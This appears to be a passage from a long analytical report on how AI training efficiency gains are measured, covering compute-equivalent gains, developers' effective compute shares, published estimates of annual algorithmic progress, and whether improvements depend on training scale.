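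They consider some of these figures implausibly high, but even the lower ones differ by a factor of 13. Rankings of current models can also change with the test. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. Converting these scores into effective compute would put OpenAI first on the combined index and Anthropic first on software engineering.

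An efficiency gain can depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that a Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one.

### When the old method cannot catch up

Some new methods do things that the old one could not do with any amount of compute. In these cases C′ does not exist, and the gain is undefined. Davidson and colleagues give the example of agents that run code, browse the web and store memories. A bare language model cannot do these things at any size, so they suggest comparing one agent design with another.

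A finite but enormous gain can be more misleading because it looks like a measurement. When Minerva also answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer, the estimated gain on MATH rose to a factor of 1.2 million. A gain this large may mean that the new method is extremely good, or that extra compute barely helped the old method on that test. Larsen points out that if LSTMs stopped improving on some benchmark, switching to Transformers could count as a millionfold gain even if the difference in capability was small. If that gain were used to calculate shares of the world's effective compute, the developer with Transformers would have practically all of it. Hernandez and Brown recommend showing the whole curve of performance against compute in such cases.

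The same difficulty limits the 44-fold gain reported in "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks." AlexNet did what no earlier system had done, and the paper does not try to estimate how much compute older methods would have needed to match it. The 44-fold figure therefore leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. The paper says new capabilities probably account for more of the progress in AI than the savings it could measure.

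Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make efficiency gains look larger than they are. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That apparent gain of about 30 times leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation would not have let the same developer surpass the teacher by using 30 times more compute. When a follower distills another developer's model, part of its apparent efficiency may therefore come from that developer's compute.

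### Gains that pretraining loss does not register

Pretraining loss seems a natural yardstick because it falls smoothly as compute increases. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a common measure for all developers. (Perplexity is another way to express loss.) Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence a model acquires by learning to predict a very large body of data.

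Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling study, replied within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but objects that it does not register what models learn from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from this reply for four OpenAI models:

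| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Measured by loss, o1 has no gain over GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 is the best of the four models. The capability index places o1 far ahead of GPT-4o, and o3 ahead of GPT-4.5. The index is better for comparing what holders can do with their models, since loss leaves out a stage of training. Loss is still useful for isolating progress in pretraining.

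Loss is also hard to compare across developers when they measure it on different data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. Anthropic also used its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare how fast the two companies' losses fall, but they can't tell from those losses which company is ahead. A loss-based estimate of effective shares would need a test set that all developers used and none had trained on.

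### Thinking time

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the first ones matched ordinary models with about 10 times the pretraining compute on some benchmarks. Loss does not capture this gain either. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

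Part of this gain comes from shifting compute from training to inference. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and has a second model choose the best. The system matched a model with 26 times the training compute, but each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce. That expense is well worth it for a holder with a few hard problems to solve, but may be unaffordable for one with millions of customers.

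The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model more efficient if it reaches the same performance with less training or inference compute. However, this definition leaves unclear whether a model is more efficient if it uses less of one but more of the other. A compute-equivalent gain for a reasoning model therefore needs a stated inference budget. Without one, a developer could raise its model's measured training efficiency just by using more inference compute.

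### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, although it very likely used less training compute. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

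Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to post-training. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Its example is a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after $20 million of pretraining. If a dollar buys the same compute in both cases, total training compute falls by a factor of 202 / 22, or about 9.

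These figures are illustrative because OpenAI has not published the compute behind either model. Even so, if GPT-4.5's method is the reference, GPT-5's effective compute exceeded GPT-4.5's physical compute on the tasks where GPT-5 did better. Ranking the two models by FLOP alone would have put them in the wrong order for those tasks.

GPT-5 was not necessarily cheaper to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. The compute-equivalent gain, like the European Commission's count of training compute, leaves out research into better methods.

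### Why shared gains cancel

To compare holders, let C₁, C₂ and so on be their physical training compute, and g₁, g₂ and so on their gains over the same reference method. The first holder's effective share is

s₁ = g₁C₁ / (g₁C₁ + g₂C₂ + …)

If every holder has the same gain, the gain cancels out of every term, leaving the first holder's share of physical compute. The table shows an example with two holders, one with 60 units and the other with 40.

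| Case | Larger holder's effective compute | Smaller holder's effective compute | Smaller holder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Both double their efficiency | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| Only the smaller holder triples its efficiency | 60 | 120 | 67% |
| The larger holder then copies the method | 180 | 120 | 40% |

Only the ratio of the efficiency gains matters. The smaller holder would match the larger one's effective compute if it were 1.5 times as efficient, however quickly both were improving. Even very fast progress in training methods therefore doesn't undermine compute share as a measure, unless some holders progress more than others. How long the smaller holder keeps its 67% depends on how soon the larger one copies the method.

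The choice of reference method can also leave the shares unchanged. If an analyst switches to an older reference that needs 10 times as much compute for every result, all the gains rise tenfold and the shares stay the same. The shares can change if that factor varies with scale. They can also change with the choice of performance measure, because one holder may lead in coding and another in mathematics.

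A shared gain can still narrow the gap in performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares frontier developers, who keep increasing their spending on compute, with developers of "meek" models, who do not. It assumes that improvements in algorithms, data and hardware reach both groups equally, and writes the gap in loss between them as

ΔL = A × C_meek^(−α) − A × C_frontier^(−α)

where C is effective compute. If a shared gain multiplies both amounts by g, the gap shrinks by a factor of g^α. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a tenfold shared gain makes the gap about 11% smaller while each developer's share of effective compute stays the same.

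A published method may not benefit everyone equally. If it works best in very large training runs, or needs a lot of inference for each answer, holders with few chips will gain less from it than their larger rivals, and shares of effective compute will change even though the method is available to everyone.

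## Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves

A developer whose methods are a year out of date needs twice its rivals' compute to match them if training efficiency doubles every year, and ten times as much if efficiency rises tenfold. Published estimates of the annual gain cover this range and extend well beyond it.

### Two ways to measure progress from released models

The cleanest test would be to train models at frontier scale with both old and new methods, but few outsiders could afford that. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments on very small models and found modest gains. Most other estimates use models that developers have already released, and require each model's release date, estimated training compute and some measure of capability.

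One method tracks the least compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The researcher picks a narrow band of scores, finds the first model in that band, and looks for later models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. If the first model took 10²⁵ FLOP and one released two years later took 10²⁴, the requirement fell tenfold, or about 3.2-fold a year.

This method assumes little about how compute relates to capability, but each band contains only a few models, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that extrapolating from this pair gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, a year.

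The estimated pace also depends on the level of capability used as the target. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that estimates for image classifiers could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Old methods soon reach an easy target with extra compute alone, so better methods seem to contribute little, but old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all the progress is attributed to better methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied a version of this approach to language models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that training efficiency improved 16- to 60-fold a year.

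The second method fits an equation that relates capability to compute and time. It can use every model in the data instead of only the few that set records, but if the equation is wrong, the estimated rate of improvement will be too.

### Threefold a year between 2012 and 2023

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published or newly measured losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and training tokens both become more productive over time. In simplified notation:

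L = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The rates p and q measure how fast each parameter and each token becomes more useful, and A, B, α and β are constants. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate p + q even if N and D stay fixed.

In the preferred version of the equation, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months. Both figures mean that efficiency improves roughly threefold a year. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got 1.5- to 64-fold a year, so the threefold estimate is much less certain than it looks.

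Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. This is an extrapolation, since no comparison in the data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold, and methods that help large models may do little for small ones. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and the rest to better methods. The Transformer alone improved efficiency by an estimated factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of average progress, though the interval runs from 3 to 46.

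The study covers only pretraining. It also cannot separate better algorithms from better data, since either one lets a model learn more from the same number of tokens.

### Putting 179 models on one scale

Extending the record past 2023 with a single benchmark is difficult because tests that GPT-2 could attempt are trivial for GPT-5, and GPT-2 would have scored zero on tests that challenge GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking benchmarks through models that had taken several of them. Its dataset contains 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and includes only models with at least four scores.

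They assume that a model m with capability C_m, taking a benchmark b with difficulty D_b, scores

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The equation contains no dates or compute figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

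The zero point is arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses the same equation but reports a 90% interval for each model, and it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two of its benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

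Only the differences between models' ECI values are meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. The scale therefore suits questions about general progress better than questions about who leads in a particular field, such as programming.

### From capability scores to a sixfold annual gain

To turn capability into efficiency, Ho and colleagues assume a straight-line relation between capability and the natural logarithm of training compute:

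C = k log F + b

Here C is capability (not compute, as in earlier formulas) and F is training compute in FLOP. The slope k measures how much capability increases with extra compute when the method is fixed. The intercept b measures the quality of the method, because a model with a higher b gets more capability from the same compute.

They first estimate k from families of models that one developer trained at different sizes with the same algorithms and data. Any difference in capability within a family should therefore come from compute. Three of Meta's Llama families, with four models each, had enough data for this estimate and gave an average k of 0.168. At that value, ten times more compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units of capability, which is roughly nine points on the ECI.

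With k fixed, they calculate b for each model by subtracting k log F from its capability. Among the most capable models at the time of their release, excluding those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that kept its training runs the same size would thus have gained about 0.3 units a year from better methods. To get the same improvement from compute alone, it would have needed to multiply its compute by

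exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year. This estimate depends heavily on k, because k is in an exponent, and each Llama family gives a different estimate.

| Family used for k | k | Annual rise in b | Annual efficiency gain, most capable models | Annual efficiency gain, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 8-fold |
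| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 30-fold |

(The paper calculates the gains from unrounded inputs.) When k is lower, compute accounts for less of the observed progress and better methods account for more. Each unit of capability also corresponds to more compute. Together, these effects raise the estimate from 4-fold to 20-fold when k falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

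The ECI scores that Epoch AI published in December 2025 show why Llama 3.1 is an outlier. Its largest version has 50 times as many parameters as its smallest but scores only 12 points higher. In the original LLaMA family, a ninefold difference in parameters came with a 17.5-point gap. But the interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model runs from 94 to 121, so a slope fitted to four such models is very imprecise. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result, though they found no strong reason to drop it.

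For the last column of the table, Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation using the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones. The most capable models can have an unremarkable b, because a developer can take the lead in capability with mediocre methods and an enormous training run. The central estimate rose to about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40, so the best methods were apparently improving faster than the methods behind the most capable models. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because a model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated looks more efficient than it is and is more likely to be included among those with the highest b.

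Other ways of analysing the same data give a wider spread.

| Approach | Annual efficiency gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| The same, with distilled models included | 5-fold | about 2 to 40 |
| k from all models together | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Least compute within ten capability bands | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

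The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods, so fitting a line to all of them attributes some of the benefit of those methods to compute. The family approach avoids this problem but relies on only a dozen models. All the approaches assume that a better method helps small and large training runs equally.

### When methods influence the choice of compute

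Developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can distort estimates like the 2024 one, which assumes that all developers in the same year have equally good methods. If the quality of methods varies with the size of training runs, the fit will attribute some of the methods' effect to compute, or the reverse.

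For example, suppose that tenfold compute adds 10 points to a score with a fixed method, and that better methods add 5 points a year on average. The true efficiency gain is then 10^(5/10), or 3.2-fold a year. Two developers each increase their compute tenfold every two years, which adds another 5 points a year, so the average score rises by 10 points a year. One developer always has 10 times as much compute as the other. An analyst can see compute, dates and scores, but not the quality of the methods.

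| Who has the better method? | Score gap between the two developers | Annual rise the analyst credits to compute | Annual rise left for better methods | Estimated efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.2-fold |
| The larger developer, by 5 points | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.5-fold |
| The smaller developer, by 5 points | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 32-fold |

The true gain is the same in all three cases. When the larger developer has the better method, the estimated effect of compute is too large and the estimate of progress is too low. Both errors reverse when the smaller developer has the better method.

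Whitfill found the same pattern in simulations that used the dates and dataset sizes in the 2024 data. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when dataset size and method quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

Nobody knows the direction of the real bias. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a firm with excellent methods may not need a very large training run to beat its rivals. The same uncertainty affects compute share as a measure of concentration.

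Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent on training data, β in the equation for loss, at about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. If selection bias caused the entire difference, the study overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and a gain of threefold a year would shrink to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference, which is that the models in their data vary in size.

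The objection applies less to the sixfold estimate, because Ho and colleagues measured k within families that share a method. But it may apply to their regression on compute and release date. That regression gave 20-fold, which is consistent with smaller developers having better methods than larger ones, though noise could also explain it.

### Data that outsiders lack

The largest gap in the evidence is post-training compute. Developers publish little about it, so analysts often have to rely mainly on pretraining compute, even though benchmark scores reflect both stages. If a new model used as much compute in post-training as in pretraining and an analyst counted only the pretraining, the model would look twice as efficient as it was.

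Estimates based on pretraining loss do not capture gains from post-training. They would show almost no progress between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, according to oaoage.

The omission matters more now than it did in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Better methods and more reinforcement learning both contributed, but the public data isn't enough to separate their effects. Anthropic once estimated the efficiency gain from post-training at threefold a year, but called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it.

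Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would raise scores without a matching rise in general ability. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers publicise with similar ones they don't. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised tests, equal to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. Even if the gap is real, tuning would inflate the estimated annual rate of progress only if it became more effective over time.

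A larger error could come from the compute figures. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that this figure includes post-training. A commenter replied that because McCandlish said only "most", the largest models could have used more.

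If an analyst overestimates a model's compute by a factor of three, the calculated b is too low by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18, which is more than half a year of measured progress. Estimates based on inflated figures for recent Claude models would therefore understate how fast efficiency has improved. McCandlish also said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, but did not give an annual rate.

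OpenAI's recent disclosure doesn't provide a rate of efficiency improvement either. Cotra and Denain calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs, better algorithms and better data could all lower the loss, and separating their effects would require knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

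Developers have figures for how fast their training efficiency improves but treat them as trade secrets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gained unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

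### What the estimates support

Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess, counting all training compute, is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho adds that this guess might change from day to day.

One simple comparison suggests a rate in the lower part of this range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. The result implies an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, or about 30- to 3,000-fold over five years. The comparison covers only one pair of models on one test, but it avoids having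 to estimate how compute and methods grew together across hundreds of models.

A tenfold annual gain would also make DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times as efficient. That is hard to believe because the two models have broadly similar designs. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the improvement, but is not convinced by the million-fold figure.

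There is good evidence that training efficiency at least doubles each year. The sixfold estimate, the gpt-oss-20b comparison and the older study have different weaknesses, but all have central values of at least 2. Only the harshest interpretation of Whitfill's objection implies a much slower rate, and it applies only to the 2024 study. The evidence is too weak to show whether the yearly gain is closer to threefold or tenfold, or whether the pace has recently increased.

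An average rate also can't be used on its own to correct compute shares, because a gain that all holders enjoy cancels out. It has to be combined with how far a developer's methods lag behind the latest ones. The table assumes steady improvement and shows how much extra compute a developer needs if its methods are six months old. The last column shows how long a developer with the latest methods would need to match a result that a rival achieves today with 10 times as much compute.

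| Annual efficiency gain | Extra compute needed with six-month-old methods | Time to match a rival's result with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4 times | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 1.7 times | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.4 times | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 3.2 times | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 7.1 times | 7 months |

If one developer has twice as much compute and another has methods that are six months newer, their effective compute is equal when training efficiency improves fourfold a year. The first developer has more if the annual gain is twofold, and the second has more if it is tenfold. Most of the published intervals include fourfold, so current estimates can't settle which developer is ahead.

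## Whether efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run

Most of these annual rates are based on the assumption that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. If it helps large runs more, a holder with ten times as much compute as another has more than ten times the effective compute, even when both use the same method.

### Parallel shifts and steeper curves

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the part of a model's loss above the floor falls along a roughly straight line as compute increases. A scale-independent improvement shifts the line to the left without changing its slope. For instance, the new method might need half as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss, whatever the size of the run. A scale-dependent improvement makes the line steeper, so the saving grows as runs get larger.

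Suppose the old method's loss is L∞ + A × C^(−α) and the new method's is L∞ + B × C^(−β). Setting the two losses equal gives the gain for a run of size C with the new method:

gain(C) = (A / B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant. If β is larger than α, the gain grows as a power of compute; with an exponent of 0.1, a run with ten times the compute has a 26% larger gain. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks with scale, and the new method may be worse than the old one above a certain size.

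### Small gains from individual changes

Gundlach and colleagues first tested important improvements individually. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. A newer way to encode each token's position in the text gave a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (a simple operation applied to the numbers inside each layer) gave 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the training adjustments made less than 5% difference.

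These gains do not multiply. If they did, a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured gain at that loss was 7.9. For four changes made since the original Transformer, the product of the separate estimates is 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might perform worse than a complete Model T because the parts do not fit together, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's contribution. Multiplying the gains from a series of published improvements will therefore probably overestimate total progress.

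Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenization brings the total small-scale gain to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies.

### A steeper curve from LSTMs to Transformers

To see whether scale could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and modern Transformers of several sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. Loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. By the formula above, the Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.39. The gain was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a lower loss. The fitted curves imply that a Transformer needs about 30 times as much compute to reach the lower loss.

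The original Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes between them as scale-independent. But even this small difference, if it is real and persists, would double the efficiency gain as training compute grows from 10¹⁵ to 10²² FLOP.

The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identify is in the balance between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times as much compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later found that the two should grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the benefit of this change from Chinchilla's fitted curve instead of testing it. Their formula gives an efficiency gain of about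 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 18 times at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the mistake mattered little until training runs became large.

Extending all these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the largest runs of 2023, gives the following total.

| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | 3.7 |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

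The two scale-dependent changes account for a factor of 1,309 in the total gain of 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divide the credit by logarithms, which gives these two changes 88% of it (log 1,309 / log 3,360). For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

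The weak point is the extrapolation, since the total describes runs roughly 100,000 times larger than the largest LSTM run. The curves fit the small models very well, but a small error in their slopes becomes a large one over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also concede that careful tuning at every size might have given LSTMs a better slope, since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

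Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic and says the degree of scale dependence could itself change with scale. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Progress that depends on the baseline

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, uses a simple hypothetical example to show how scale-dependent gains can look like continuing innovation. In the example, Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the size of 2018's training runs and 10N times as efficient at the size of 2025's. Developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their runs. Their efficiency rises tenfold in seven years, or about 39% a year, when measured against the LSTM, but stays constant when measured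 against the 2018 Transformer.

Both measurements are correct, but the LSTM baseline shows how much compute developers saved by not using LSTMs, while the Transformer baseline shows whether they improved their methods after 2018. For the same reason, the mixture-of-experts series discussed earlier improves quickly against LSTMs and not at all against ordinary Transformers.

The finding of no progress also depends on the assumption that mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies that found larger gains over ordinary Transformers, about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. In both, the gain grew with compute. If that is right, the series also shows progress when measured against ordinary Transformers.

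The most useful baseline for comparing holders is a method that one of them might use. No competitor of OpenAI or Google trains frontier models with LSTMs, so an enormous efficiency gain over LSTMs is weak evidence of either company's lead.

### Which improvements depend on scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) divides improvements into two groups. Compute-dependent improvements help little or even do harm in small training runs but help more in large ones, while compute-independent improvements help about equally at any size. Using published results, the paper estimates gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, and classes both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent improvements it examined had gains of 1.7 times or less. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), an account of the work, co-author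 Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of all historical gains were compute-dependent.

This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues that the largest gains came from methods that work best at scale. However, Sanderson and colleagues based many of their classifications on where developers use a method, not on its measured gain at several sizes. They also tested some of the methods on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps.

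| Change to the model | Group | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token consults fewer others) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and Flash Attention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

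Neither method in the top two rows shows a benefit at either model size, although Sanderson and colleagues interpret the rising gains in those rows as support for their classification. The combined gain from the methods they classify as independent fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so on these figures those methods help small training runs more than large ones.

The exact values are also doubtful. In the larger model, both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, so by the paper's definition their gains should have been at least 1. In any case, two model sizes and short training runs are too little evidence to establish a trend.

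Reinforcement learning provides a clearer example of methods whose ranking reverses as compute grows. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares two common methods across more than 1,200 training runs. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an attempt will turn out, while GRPO has no critic and compares attempts at the same task. When training used little compute, the critic saved enough attempts to make up for the compute it required. At larger scales, GRPO could match PPO with less training compute. A small developer that copied a large developer's choice of GRPO might therefore lose efficiency.

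Nobody has published a curve of this kind for post-training as a whole. Forethought expects gains from post-training to depend strongly on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before reinforcement learning can reward success. Epoch AI similarly thinks that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste. Forethought also cites evidence of the opposite pattern, from a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but became counterproductive with enough compute.

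Recent progress at the leading laboratories does not show whether efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports McCandlish's statement that more efficient training lets models become more capable with the same compute or less. Such gains cannot come from enlarging the training runs, but they could still depend on scale, because a method discovered at 10²⁵ FLOP might not help a developer limited to 10²³ FLOP.

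The recent acceleration in OpenAI's published losses is also inconclusive. Cotra and Denain plot the losses against release dates rather than compute, so the acceleration could come from larger training runs on an unchanged curve of loss against compute, a parallel shift of that curve, or a steeper curve.

### How a laboratory's own estimate changes

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how a laboratory can measure how much of its progress depends on larger training runs. Davidson asks whether automated AI research could improve methods very rapidly while compute stayed almost fixed, but the calculation is also useful for comparing holders.

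In the example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it estimates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of

10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

This gain includes any benefit the new methods get from the larger run. To remove it, the company trains a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model. The gain at constant scale is then

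(2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5

The correction is modest because the company's training runs grew only threefold between the two measurements. Davidson thinks laboratories measure their progress every few months, which would keep the inflation small. The inflation could be larger in an estimate that compares today's largest runs with the methods of ten years ago.

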